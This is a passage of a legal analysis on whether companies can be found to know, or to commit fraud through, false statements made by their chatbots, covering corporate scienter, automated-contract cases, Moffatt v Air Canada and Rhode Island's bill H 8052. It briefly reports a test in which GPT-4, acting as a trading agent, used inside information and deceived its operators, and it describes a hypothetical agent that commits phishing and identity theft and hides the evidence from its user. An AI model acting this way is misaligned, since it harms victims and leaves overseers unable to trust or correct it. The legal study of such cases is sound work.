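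Public figures cannot rely on negligence, so the objection that these rules discourage companies from looking for errors keeps some force in their cases. Under *Walters*, measuring a model's overall error rate creates only general knowledge, which does not harm the company and may help it show care. The company is at risk if it finds a particular falsehood and leaves it uncorrected, but it can avoid that risk by correcting the falsehood. The rules therefore discourage companies only from looking for specific falsehoods that would be expensive to fix, such as invented crimes attributed to thousands of minor politicians.

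These cases might also discourage developers from using probes on live conversations. A probe that flagged individual answers as knowing falsehoods would give the company the kind of specific warning that was missing in *Walters*, and an employee who read the flags and did nothing would be an obvious person to sue. Cason's phrase "any way of knowing" could be read to cover a company that had such a probe but left it switched off. *St. Amant* points the other way, because it requires actual doubt, and an unused probe has not caused anyone to doubt an answer.

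## How a company can be said to know what its model said

It may be that nobody at the fund knew its chatbot was denying the 4% charge. The manager who runs the website has never read a conversation, and the person who set the charge has never used the chatbot. Under *Walters* and *Page*, a claim that depends on knowledge would then probably fail. But in earlier cases courts have combined knowledge that was scattered among a company's employees, examined the state of mind of whoever programmed a machine that made contracts without human involvement at the time, and held companies responsible for what their machines told customers.

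### Adding up what employees know

Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew large sums in cash from a branch of the Bank of New England 31 times. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a case summary, explains that the bank had to report a withdrawal of more than $10,000 even if the customer used several cheques, each for less than that. Prosecutors charged the bank with knowingly and wilfully failing to report. An employee who saw the withdrawals might not have known about the rule, while colleagues who knew the rule had not seen the withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's "knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", and they convicted the bank.

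In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, and that a company should not escape a duty because it has divided up the knowledge too. Wilfulness was a separate element, which jurors could find in the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations.

Pooling employees' knowledge suits a duty to report, because the bank had all the information it needed to fill in the form. Fraud also requires dishonesty, and American courts disagree about how to establish that a company was dishonest. In securities cases, this problem is called corporate scienter. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit refused to pool and considered only the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it.

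The Seventh Circuit was also wary of combining different employees' knowledge to establish an intent to deceive, but in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008) it let plaintiffs plead corporate scienter without naming the guilty person. Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved such an announcement. The Second Circuit accepted similar reasoning the same year. In *In re Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit listed the people whose knowledge counts: whoever made the statement, anyone who authorised, prepared, reviewed or supplied information for it, and senior managers who tolerated it afterwards.

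In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but the agent who recommended it to the buyers did not. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words, because two innocent states of mind do not make a dishonest one. The result would have been different if the owner had kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead the buyers.

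These rules are much less useful when nobody wrote the statement. Posner's inference depends on a chain of approval, but nobody reads a chatbot's answer before it goes out. Even an absurd answer, such as a promise to pay customers for leaving, would therefore not be evidence that an official knew about it. The only people on the Sixth Circuit's list who usually still matter are those who supplied the chatbot's information and managers who tolerated a falsehood after hearing of it.

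In Variant D, where the chatbot read an old price list, employees may have relevant knowledge that can be pooled. Suppose that one employee set the 4% charge, a second knows that the chatbot answers from a folder of documents, and a third knows that nobody has updated the folder since before the charge existed. Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, the fund knows that its chatbot is misinforming customers. Under *Armstrong*, the employees' separate knowledge does not add up to fraud, because all three are honest and only failed to share what they knew. *Armstrong* gives the better answer for a fraud claim, unless someone arranged the work so that nobody would combine these facts.

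In the other variants, pooling the employees' knowledge achieves almost nothing. They know the charge, but none of them knows that this model will deny it, so their combined knowledge doesn't include that fact either.

### What the programmer knew

The leading case on the state of mind behind a contract made by computer comes from Singapore. B2C2, a trading company, traded on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, using software designed by its director, Boonen. If market data ran short, the software used an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that generated most of the exchange's orders, which left few orders on the market. On the night of 19 April the exchange automatically bought ether for two customers at the best price available, which was Boonen's emergency price, about 250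 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that a contract should not stand if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but no human had known about these trades when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that where both sides trade through deterministic programs, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and was acting to exploit that. The test covers the period from the programming to the contract, so it also applies to a person who learned of the mistake later and left the program running. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had chosen the price mainly to keep his software working and to protect B2C2 from surprises. He had not thought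 in any detail about who might accept it, and the court upheld the trades.

Critics of the trial judgment had objected that nobody can know about a mistake that has not yet happened. The majority replied that knowing of the type of mistake is enough. This is easier for a plaintiff to prove than what *Walters* required, which was knowledge about a particular answer. But "only ever" is still a strict test, because knowing that some of a model's answers about charges will be false, as its developer does, falls far short of knowing that they always will be.

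Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Mance's test is an attractive rule for undoing windfalls. If the fund has kept the customer's $2,000, similar reasoning supports giving it back. But the test would be far too broad for fraud. It would make almost every false statement a knowing one, because anyone who knows both what the chatbot wrote and what the fund charges can see that the answer was false.

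In *United States v. Coscia*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 2017, evidence from a trading program and its programmer helped prove the defendant's intent. Michael Coscia, a commodity futures trader, had a programmer write software that placed a small order he wanted to fill and then much larger orders on the opposite side, which pushed the price in his favor. The software cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone began to accept them, or once the small order was filled. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy. Coscia's crime, known as spoofing, is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. Prosecutors didn't have to show what he was thinking when a particular order went out, and the software's cancellation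 rules were good evidence of what he had planned.

The design of a company's automated system also matters when fraudsters trick the system with false information. According to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), the company will struggle in an English court unless it can prove that it built the system to rely on that information being true.

Boonen and Coscia each chose an output. The majority in *Quoine* began by asking why the programmer had made the algorithm produce its output, but that question has no answer for the sentence "withdrawals are free", because nobody programmed the model to produce it. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. A language model can nearly meet the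 first half of that definition, since software can switch off the randomness in its choice of words, but it does not meet the second. Boonen's mind was relevant because he had written the rule, and repeatability was only a sign of that. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The gap is clearest when an agent is misaligned. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, used inside information and then deceived its operators about it. The result looks like Coscia's scheme without the rules for cancelling orders, and an investigator who searched the code for a plan to deceive would not find one.

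Developers also leave other records. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) relays a suggestion, which cites *Quoine*, that for machine-learned software courts will focus on the training data and on tests of the output. The suggestion concerns negligence, but the same records can prove knowledge. If the fund's written instructions told the chatbot to deny all charges, they would be as useful to the customer as the cancelling rules were to Coscia's prosecutors. If training only rewarded withdrawals, the developer chose that reward but may never have considered what the model would say to obtain it.

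The programmer's route is more promising in Variant C, where the chatbot wrote "definitely" on a nearly even split. Suppose the developer's tests show that when the model writes "definitely" it is right only 60% of the time. The developer then knows that a class of statements expresses more certainty than the model's record supports, although it has never heard of this fund. That is knowledge of a type of mistake, as in *Quoine*, and it comes close to meeting the second limb of section 526. The customer still has a problem, because the developer has this knowledge but the fund made the statement to her.

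### When nobody wrote the plan down

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opaque systems defeat the law's intent tests altogether. Human beings can be cross-examined and leave emails behind. A neural network spreads its decisions across thousands of artificial neurons, and even its creators may be unable to say how it reached them. Bathaee sorts intent tests by what they examine:

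- *effect intent*, whether someone intended a prohibited result, as in market manipulation;
- *basis intent*, what reasons someone had for their conduct, as in parts of securities and antitrust law;
- *gatekeeping intent*, such as the discriminatory purpose required for some constitutional claims.

On this argument, an operator who cannot predict an AI system's decisions did not intend their effects, and if the system's decisions cannot be explained, there are no reasons to examine. Bathaee adds that little can be inferred about the people who built or deployed the system, because they could not foresee what it would do either.

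The part about reasons is dated, since experts can now examine a model's written reasoning and activations, though not conclusively. The part about foresight was always open to the objection that people often predict things they cannot explain. A developer can learn that a model denies charges without understanding why, and a few thousand test questions would show how often it does. Opacity therefore protects an honest developer from a finding of intent only where testing would also have missed the problem.

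Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where AI only assists a human decision, the existing tests should mostly still work. Where it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent the system is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. In the fund's case, this would count against a company that let an opaque model answer questions about money and read none of the transcripts. These are sensible precautions, but a company can be lax about all of them and still sincerely believe that its chatbot tells the truth, so a finding of scienter based on them would be close to a finding of negligence.

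Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, draw on an older model for holding one person to account for what another party did. Under Roman law a slave was not a legal person, but a master who let a slave manage a fund could be liable for the slave's dealings. Liability was full if the slave had acted on the master's orders and limited to the value of the fund if the deal merely related to managing it. Mukherjee and Chang want a similar fiction for AI, which they call permeable because a court looks through the system to the human choices behind it. Three observable features stand in for human fault:

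| What a court examines in the system | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent |
| Predictive processing | Foresight |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care |

The court then draws a graph of who influenced what, from the developer and anyone who fine-tuned the model to the deployer and the user, and uses it to apportion blame. Gervais and Nay ask when the law should treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional, whereas Mukherjee and Chang treat the system as evidence about people. Their five case studies include a car collision, a biased hiring tool and a price-fixing cartel, but no fraud case.

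In the fund's case, the graph would help decide where to look. If the same model also denies charges at a dozen other companies, its training is the likely cause, and the customer should ask for the developer's test results. If it does so only at the fund, the cause is more likely to be in the fund's instructions or documents. The direction of the errors also matters. If the chatbot sometimes overstates charges and sometimes understates them, the mistakes suggest that it was badly made. Errors that always favour the fund are a reason to search the fund's emails.

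The inference from goal-directedness to intent is much weaker. Training can give a system a goal that nobody wanted, as it did with the video-game agent that ignored the coin. A chatbot's goal is therefore a good reason to investigate the people who trained it, but it is poor evidence that they shared the goal. Safety architecture is better evidence because people choose whether to install a check against the price list, though that choice shows whether they took care rather than what they intended.

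### Adopting the chatbot's answer

A customer can also argue that the company adopted the chatbot's statement as its own. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. When Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible despite that argument, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount*.

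In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline's chatbot was part of its website, and that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat window. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, so it owed Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, thinks this seems to be the only authority directly on the point, and that recent UK Supreme Court cases suggest English law would also recognise a duty of care. As a small-claims ruling, *Moffatt* does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not need to consider what anyone at the airline knew, because negligence did not require knowledge.

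The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English private law applies to new technology, has since addressed the question in more detail in its Legal Statement on non-deliberate harms caused by AI (7 July 2026). Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that English law still has no authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. In the Taskforce's view, a company may be liable if it holds a chatbot out as communicating for it, or represents that the chatbot's statements are correct. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's own website this way. Someone who merely passes on a text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

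For negligence, the Taskforce looks for the careless human decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the output, so it does not have to explain how a sentence with no author can be careless. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) also reports that the Taskforce considers developers and deployers "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

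Deceit is harder to prove. Under the test Enyo Law quotes, the developer or user must have intended the system to produce the false output, or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May describe the knowledge requirement slightly differently, as sufficient knowledge of the representation's "parameters". That could help a customer whose fund knew the range of things its chatbot would say about charges but hadn't seen her conversation. A court would still have to decide how much knowledge is sufficient.

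Adoption therefore establishes whose statement it was, but not what the speaker believed. A lawyer might argue that if the fund adopted the statement "withdrawals are free" and nobody at the fund believed it, then the fund made a false statement without belief in its truth, which is one of Lord Herschell's definitions of fraud. The argument fails against a fund that had tested its chatbot and honestly thought it reliable, just as an employer can trust a clerk without hearing every conversation. The argument is stronger against a fund that adopted in advance whatever the software might say and never tried to find out what that was. Even then, the customer would have to show that the fund was indifferent to the truth, not merely thoughtless.

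The adoption route gives the customer a good negligence claim in every variant, subject to the usual limits on recovering financial loss. The chatbot was on the fund's website, she asked about the fund's own charges, and the fund knew the right answer. A label saying the text came from AI would help the fund less here than on a question about the history of bonds, because customers reasonably expect a company to know its own charges. The label might help the developer more, since the developer never offered to speak for the fund.

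### The model as one more employee

None of these routes uses the model itself, which was the only thing in Variant A that represented the charge while denying it. If a functional belief is enough for knowledge, a court could in principle treat the model's belief like an employee's and add it to the company's pooled knowledge. No court appears to have done so.

The best argument for it is parity between human clerks and software. If a human clerk had lied about the charge to win a withdrawal, the fund would normally be liable for the clerk's deceit, even if every manager was honest. When software in the same functional state does the job, that liability disappears, although the customer loses the same $2,000. The First Circuit pooled employees' knowledge so that a company could not avoid its duties by dividing up its work.

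Agency law is an obstacle to attributing a model's knowledge to a company. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains the Taskforce's view that a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Neither point is quite decisive, because both concern whether the model can commit a wrong or act as an agent, and a court might instead treat the model's internal state as a fact about the company. Courts sometimes charge companies with knowledge of what is in their files, even though files are not legal persons.

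A more practical difficulty is deciding what would go into the pool. If everything stored in the model's weights counted, a fund that rented a chatbot would be treated as knowing most of what is on the public internet. The pool would have to be limited to what the model represented during the conversation, and evidence of that is the hardest to get.

If a court accepts that limit and a reliable probe confirms Variant A, *Armstrong v Strain* does not quite defeat the claim, because it concerned two innocent minds. On a functional view, the model's contribution was not innocent, since the model represented the statement as false. A manager at the fund also meant customers to rely on the chatbot's answers. Together, the model's state and the manager's intention supply the knowledge and intended reliance that *Nielsen* required of a human seller. Yet the fund would have committed fraud because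 of a state it could not have detected, in weights it had no right to inspect. A rival fund whose cruder chatbot denied the charge without representing the denial as false would have cost its customers just as much but committed no fraud.

That result is hard to defend if fraud is meant to imply blame. It makes more sense as a way to put pressure on developers, but the developer is not the model's employer in this analogy and did not speak to the customer. A court that wanted to hold the developer liable would do better to use the model's state as evidence of what people knew, for example if an engineer had read a probe's warnings during testing. If the developer then rented the model to the fund without passing on those warnings, the fund would have its own grievance against the developer.

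## Presumed mental states and objective standards

If nobody at the fund or the developer knew what the chatbot would say, and a court will not treat the model's own state as knowledge, a claim that requires knowledge fails. Some lawyers would solve this with a rule under which a court would either presume the state of mind from what the system did or ask instead what a reasonable company would have done. Nobody would then have to prove what the model believed.

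### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so a company could use a program to escape liability that depends on intention. They draw on the law of agency, under which a principal is responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf, and compare an AI program to an agent who has no intentions but creates risks for other people. The people and companies behind the program could be liable for what it does for them, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to the public when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. In general, they argue, replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

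*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that software that looks and acts like an agent is not legally an agent. This is correct as a statement of agency law, but it does little to weaken Ayres and Balkin's argument, because they use agency as a comparison and place every duty on humans and companies.

Courts already have two ways to deal with minds that they cannot read or that do not exist. They can ascribe an intention, treating someone as having intended a result regardless of what that person actually wanted. Or they can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with that of a hypothetical person, as negligence and contract law do. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, must meet the highest standard of care.

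Ayres and Balkin want the law to use both presumed mental states and objective standards for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a claim about a program would require only that the people who designed, maintained or deployed it had failed to act reasonably. Where the law already applies negligence, strict liability or fiduciary duty, the standard would stay the same.

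The presumption of intent gives the fund's customer only part of what she needs to prove fraud. A customer who reads that withdrawals are free may well make one, so a court would presume that the chatbot intended her to rely on its answer. But fraud also requires knowledge or recklessness about falsity, which the presumption doesn't cover because a statement's falsity is not a consequence of making it. In a short version of their argument for an Oxford law blog, Ayres and Balkin describe actors as presumed to intend consequences "given the state of their knowledge", which takes the knowledge for granted. The Restatement comment they cite does the same, treating a person as having desired a result if the person *knew* that it was substantially certain. That standard is also a good deal narrower than foreseeability.

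A fraud case therefore depends mainly on the objective standard. That standard would make the fund and the developer liable for unreasonable conduct, which would revive, for software only, something close to the rule that the House of Lords rejected in *Derry*. Ayres and Balkin point to a similar proposal for American securities law, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill, which did not become law, would have dropped scienter and imposed strict liability unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

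### Defamation without a journalist

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright. In their defamation example, someone asks a language model for a list of another person's crimes, and it lists crimes that never happened, with dates. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, even where the plaintiff need only prove negligence, because the law expects journalists to research a subject before they publish and a language model does not work that way. They compare the model instead to a defectively designed product.

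Different companies may train the model behind that product, adjust it, and offer it to the public, and each would owe duties that fit its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, keep the system up to date, and warn users when an answer has a heightened risk of being false, or of doing harm if false. A warning would not excuse a bad design. Ordinary defamation law would still apply to human users, with some additions. Someone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would have actual malice if they published the result. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check what they spread.

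Liability here depends on reasonable care, not on the presumption of intent, so Mark Walters would still have needed the evidence he lacked about what a careful developer would have done. Robert Starbuck would gain more, because he could argue that Google should have built a better filter instead of having to find a person there who had read his letters and could have acted on them.

### Whose freedom a subjective test protects

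Ayres and Balkin argue that a company can fairly be held to a stricter standard when it uses software, because the best reasons for subjective tests concern human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online-threats case to show that the defendant subjectively understood the threatening nature of his words. Justice Kagan explained that speakers who are unsure where the legal line falls, or who fear the cost of a lawsuit, will censor themselves. A program exercises no liberty and does not fear lawsuits, so on this view there is nothing to weigh against the harm.

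An objective standard works better for defamation than for fraud. In *Derry*, Lord Bramwell worried about calling honest people frauds. A chatbot has no reputation to lose, but the fund's managers do. They would have little to complain of if a lack of reasonable care led only to compensation, but a judgment for fraud would give them the same complaint as the tramway directors in that case.

Another objection is that free-speech law protects listeners. In an earlier draft, Ayres and Balkin cite the legal scholars Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski, who argued that constitutional defences of AI speech would rest on listeners' rights. Ayres and Balkin reply that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court starts from the speaker or the listener. For example, an audience's wish to hear a statement does not excuse a speaker who defames a senator with actual malice.

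This example shows that listeners cannot demand more protection than a human speaker would get, but not that they should get less. If the level of protection is the same on either basis, a reader of AI-written material about a senator could insist on the actual malice rule. Ayres and Balkin add that a subjective test is particularly out of place for programs that have no subjective intentions, but the judges in *Walters* and *Starbuck* avoided that difficulty by asking about the state of mind of people at the company.

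The threat of liability can also make developers too cautious. A developer that faces a negligence claim for every false statement about a politician might train its model not to discuss politicians, and readers would lose the true statements along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin think negligence is flexible enough to avoid chilling useful innovation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design one of the Rhode Island bills discussed below, thinks the fear is overstated. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, developers will have strong reasons to invest even when they pay for the harm it causes.

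Both replies address innovation, but the objection is about speech. A company can invest billions in a model that refuses to say anything about anyone who might sue. That is a serious problem when the subject is a public figure, but it hardly matters when the subject is a fund's own charges, because a fund worried about misquoting them can have the chatbot link to the price list.

O'Keefe et al. (2025), who want AI agents designed to obey the law, dispute the premise that programs lack intentions. They argue that an intention is largely a disposition to take steps towards an end, and that developers arguably train AI systems to have such dispositions. They are also willing to set the question aside and choose whichever rule for imputing mental states best protects society. For example, they suggest treating an AI system as "knowing" any information it received as input while running, and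 perhaps also information that it received in fine-tuning (further training on additional data) or that appeared repeatedly in its original training data.

Unlike a presumption about consequences, this rule supplies the missing knowledge. In Variant D, the chatbot received only the old price list, so the rule would not find that it knew of the charge. If the fund had put the current list in the conversation, the rule would find that it did. The rule is crude, since a model can overlook a sentence on page 180 of a document, but a court could apply it from the logs alone. (The factors that Gervais and Nay propose help with imputing intent, and do much less for knowledge.)

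### Rhode Island's H 8052

On 27 February 2026, four members of the Rhode Island House of Representatives introduced H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, which would put a presumption of this kind into statute.

Subsection (a) defines an AI system broadly enough to include any chatbot. A developer is anyone who initially trains the system, either by training a model or fine-tuning an existing one. A fund that fine-tuned a rented model might therefore count as a developer.

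Except in defamation cases, subsection (b) makes a developer liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care" it exercised, on two conditions. First, the system must have caused the injury by conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as deceit) or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. Second, neither the user nor a company that modified the system may have intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. In Variant D, the fund's negligence in supplying the old list would probably release the developer, and the customer would have to sue the fund under existing law. The bill doesn't define "injuries", so a court would also have to decide whether a purely financial loss of $2,000 counts as an injury.

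Under subsection (c), jurors, or a judge sitting alone, first ask whether a natural person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had the required mental state. If that is more likely than not, the law presumes that the system had it too. The developer can rebut this presumption only with evidence that persuades them that the system did not have the mental state. The developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

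In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence so well that a careful user would not notice. A person who did this would have known that the emails were false. Weil thinks that under current law the victims might recover nothing, because they would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The presumption is meant to keep doubts about machine minds from defeating their claim. It fits this case well because hiding the evidence is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

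Subsection (d) gives developers two "absolute" defences. One applies if the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The other applies to a "capabilities failure", in which the system falls short of what the user intended or reasonably expected, but its conduct would not be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human. Both defences extend to "liability under the common law or existing statutes", so a developer that had trained its model carelessly could use them against an ordinary negligence claim unrelated to the bill. Only subsection (b) excludes defamation, so on a literal reading the defences might also cover defamation claims.

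They also refer to a "covered model", which H 8052 never defines. The phrase is left over from the previous year's version, H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025).

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and models built from them | AI systems of any size |
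| Who can claim | People who were not users of the model | Anyone injured |
| Fault of the user or modifying company that releases the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| Presumed mental state | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Effect of the defences | Defeat strict liability | Defeat liability under other law as well |

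The change in the third row matters for false statements because everyone who deploys a language model can anticipate that it will sometimes make things up. Under H 5224, a developer could therefore have argued that the fund should have foreseen the error, whereas under H 8052 it would have to show that the fund was negligent. The second row would also have mattered to the fund's customer, because H 5224 might have excluded her as a user of the chatbot. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, Weil (2025) defended that limit by arguing that non-users had not opted in to the risks.

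None of these bills became law. A House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, and FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) lists no later action. A Senate committee did the same on 18 March with the counterpart bill, S 358, which died on 20 June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). On 26 March 2026, a committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, counts H 8052 among the bills that failed that session.

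California has enacted a narrower rule. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not help a plaintiff who has to prove knowledge.

Other states are taking a different approach. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or include related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law. A developer there could argue that a non-sentient program cannot know anything, an argument that H 8052 rules out. H 8052 does not make the system a legal person, and the two approaches are compatible if "knowledge" means only a functional state.

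### An invented citation

The presumption is least reliable when people and models produce the same falsehood in different ways. O'Keefe et al. cite *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court imposed a $5,000 sanction over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Suppose a shop owner asks a legal-research chatbot whether she can end her lease early. It answers yes and cites a court decision, with the names of the parties, a page number and a quotation. She moves out, but the decision does not exist, and she has to pay $6,000 in rent. Under subsection (c), jurors would ask what a person who wrote that citation would have known. A person might have copied it from an unreliable website or confused two cases. But if nobody can find a source for the quotation, the most likely explanation is that the person knowingly invented it. The jurors would therefore presume that the chatbot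 knew the quotation was invented.

The model may not have known that the citation it invented was false. As with the made-up stories in *St. Amant*, invention is much weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a person, but the presumption treats them alike. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people who wrote such a citation would know it was false, but that a model represents only 10 out of 100 of its invented citations as false. Jurors who reason from how people think would presume knowledge in all 100 of the model's cases. If the developers had no evidence to rebut the presumption, 90 of those findings would be wrong.

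TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed both House bills. Writing for TechNet on H 8052, Gilrein (2026) calls the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems generate output from statistical patterns and have no intent, knowledge or purpose. That it is a fiction is a weak objection, since courts often use fictions about companies. The invented citation is a stronger objection, because in that case the fiction treats an honest error as a lie. Gilrein (2025) had also complained that H 5224 conflated negligence with intentional torts, which require a different mental state.

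A developer might rely on the words "similar circumstances" to argue that the model should be compared with a person who has read millions of cases but must answer at once from memory, without a library. Such a person might honestly misremember. But if the circumstances also include an inability to tell memory from invention, the model is being compared with itself, and the presumption no longer removes the need to determine what the model knew.

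### What could rebut the presumption

It is unclear whether the ban on arguing that AI systems are incapable of mental states covers the argument that a particular model cannot distinguish its invented citations from real ones. The ban clearly covers the broader argument that no program can know anything, but not evidence that the model had high confidence in a specific citation. If the ban also covers the argument about distinguishing citations, developers will find it very hard to rebut the presumption in hallucination cases. Courts ought to allow the argument, because it concerns an ability that experts can measure and that some models may have.

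The best evidence is probably the record of what the chatbot received. If the log shows that it searched a database, found no matching cases and then wrote the citation, the human comparison is fair and the developer should lose. If the chatbot answered from memory, it would not count as knowing the case was missing under the rule suggested by O'Keefe and colleagues. An expert could add a probe's reading or the model's written reasoning, subject to the limits already discussed.

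Rerunning the question could hurt the developer. If the chatbot invents a different case each time, it probably had no settled belief that the first one was false. But the varying answers also suggest that it was guessing, and a person who presents a guess as a real citation is at least reckless. The presumption covers whatever mental state the claim requires, so if recklessness is enough, as it is for fraud, the developer has to disprove both knowledge and recklessness.

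It is reasonable to put that burden on the developer, which controls much of the evidence and under ordinary rules benefits if it disappears. Under the presumption, missing records would count against it. Small developers would find this harder, and a company that had released its model openly might never have had the logs of someone else's service. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected to H 8052 partly because developers have little visibility into how others use their models. (Its letter still described the bill as limited to non-users, which the new text was not.)

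### Whether the defences help

The defence applies only if the same conduct by a human being would not be negligent, tortious or criminal. It therefore does not cover invented citations, one of the best-known failures of language models, because a human researcher who invented a case for a client would be committing deceit. This is so even though an invented citation looks like a clear capabilities failure, since the user wanted a real case and the chatbot could not supply one. The defence would apply if the chatbot had missed an obscure case that a careful researcher might also miss, but subsection (b) would not make the developer liable for that in the first place, so the defence adds nothing against liability under the bill itself.

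The standard-of-care defence is no more helpful to the developer here, because a legal researcher is expected to check that a case exists. Even if the developer showed that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes overall than human researchers do, that would probably not be enough, because the defence refers to what the system was doing when it allegedly caused the injury.

Even a developer that disproved knowledge and recklessness could be liable, because subsection (b) also covers conduct that would be negligent in a person, and citing a case without checking it usually would be. For many injuries, the presumption would therefore not change the result. It matters when negligence law does not cover the loss, which is often true of false statements because the loss they cause is usually financial. In those cases, a mistaken finding of knowledge could determine who pays.

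A legislature could avoid most of these mistakes by presuming only that a system knew the information its logs show it received. The shop owner would then have a fraud claim if the chatbot searched for the case and found nothing, and a negligence claim if it answered from memory. Missing logs could still count against the company that should have kept them.

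## Strict liability and what it leaves out

Even a presumption limited to what a chatbot's logs show it received would leave a court deciding what a machine knew. The law could instead make the company pay for a false statement whatever anyone knew. The argument for this has five steps:

1. To apply a mental-state requirement, a court has to find out what the model, or somebody at the company, knew or believed.
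2. Evidence about the model is weak, and often nobody at the company knew of the statement.
3. The customer loses the same amount either way.
4. A court can decide whether the statement was false, whether the company must answer for it and whether it caused the loss, all without examining anybody's mind.
5. The company chose to use the chatbot, profits from it and is in the best position to improve it, so the company should pay for its errors.

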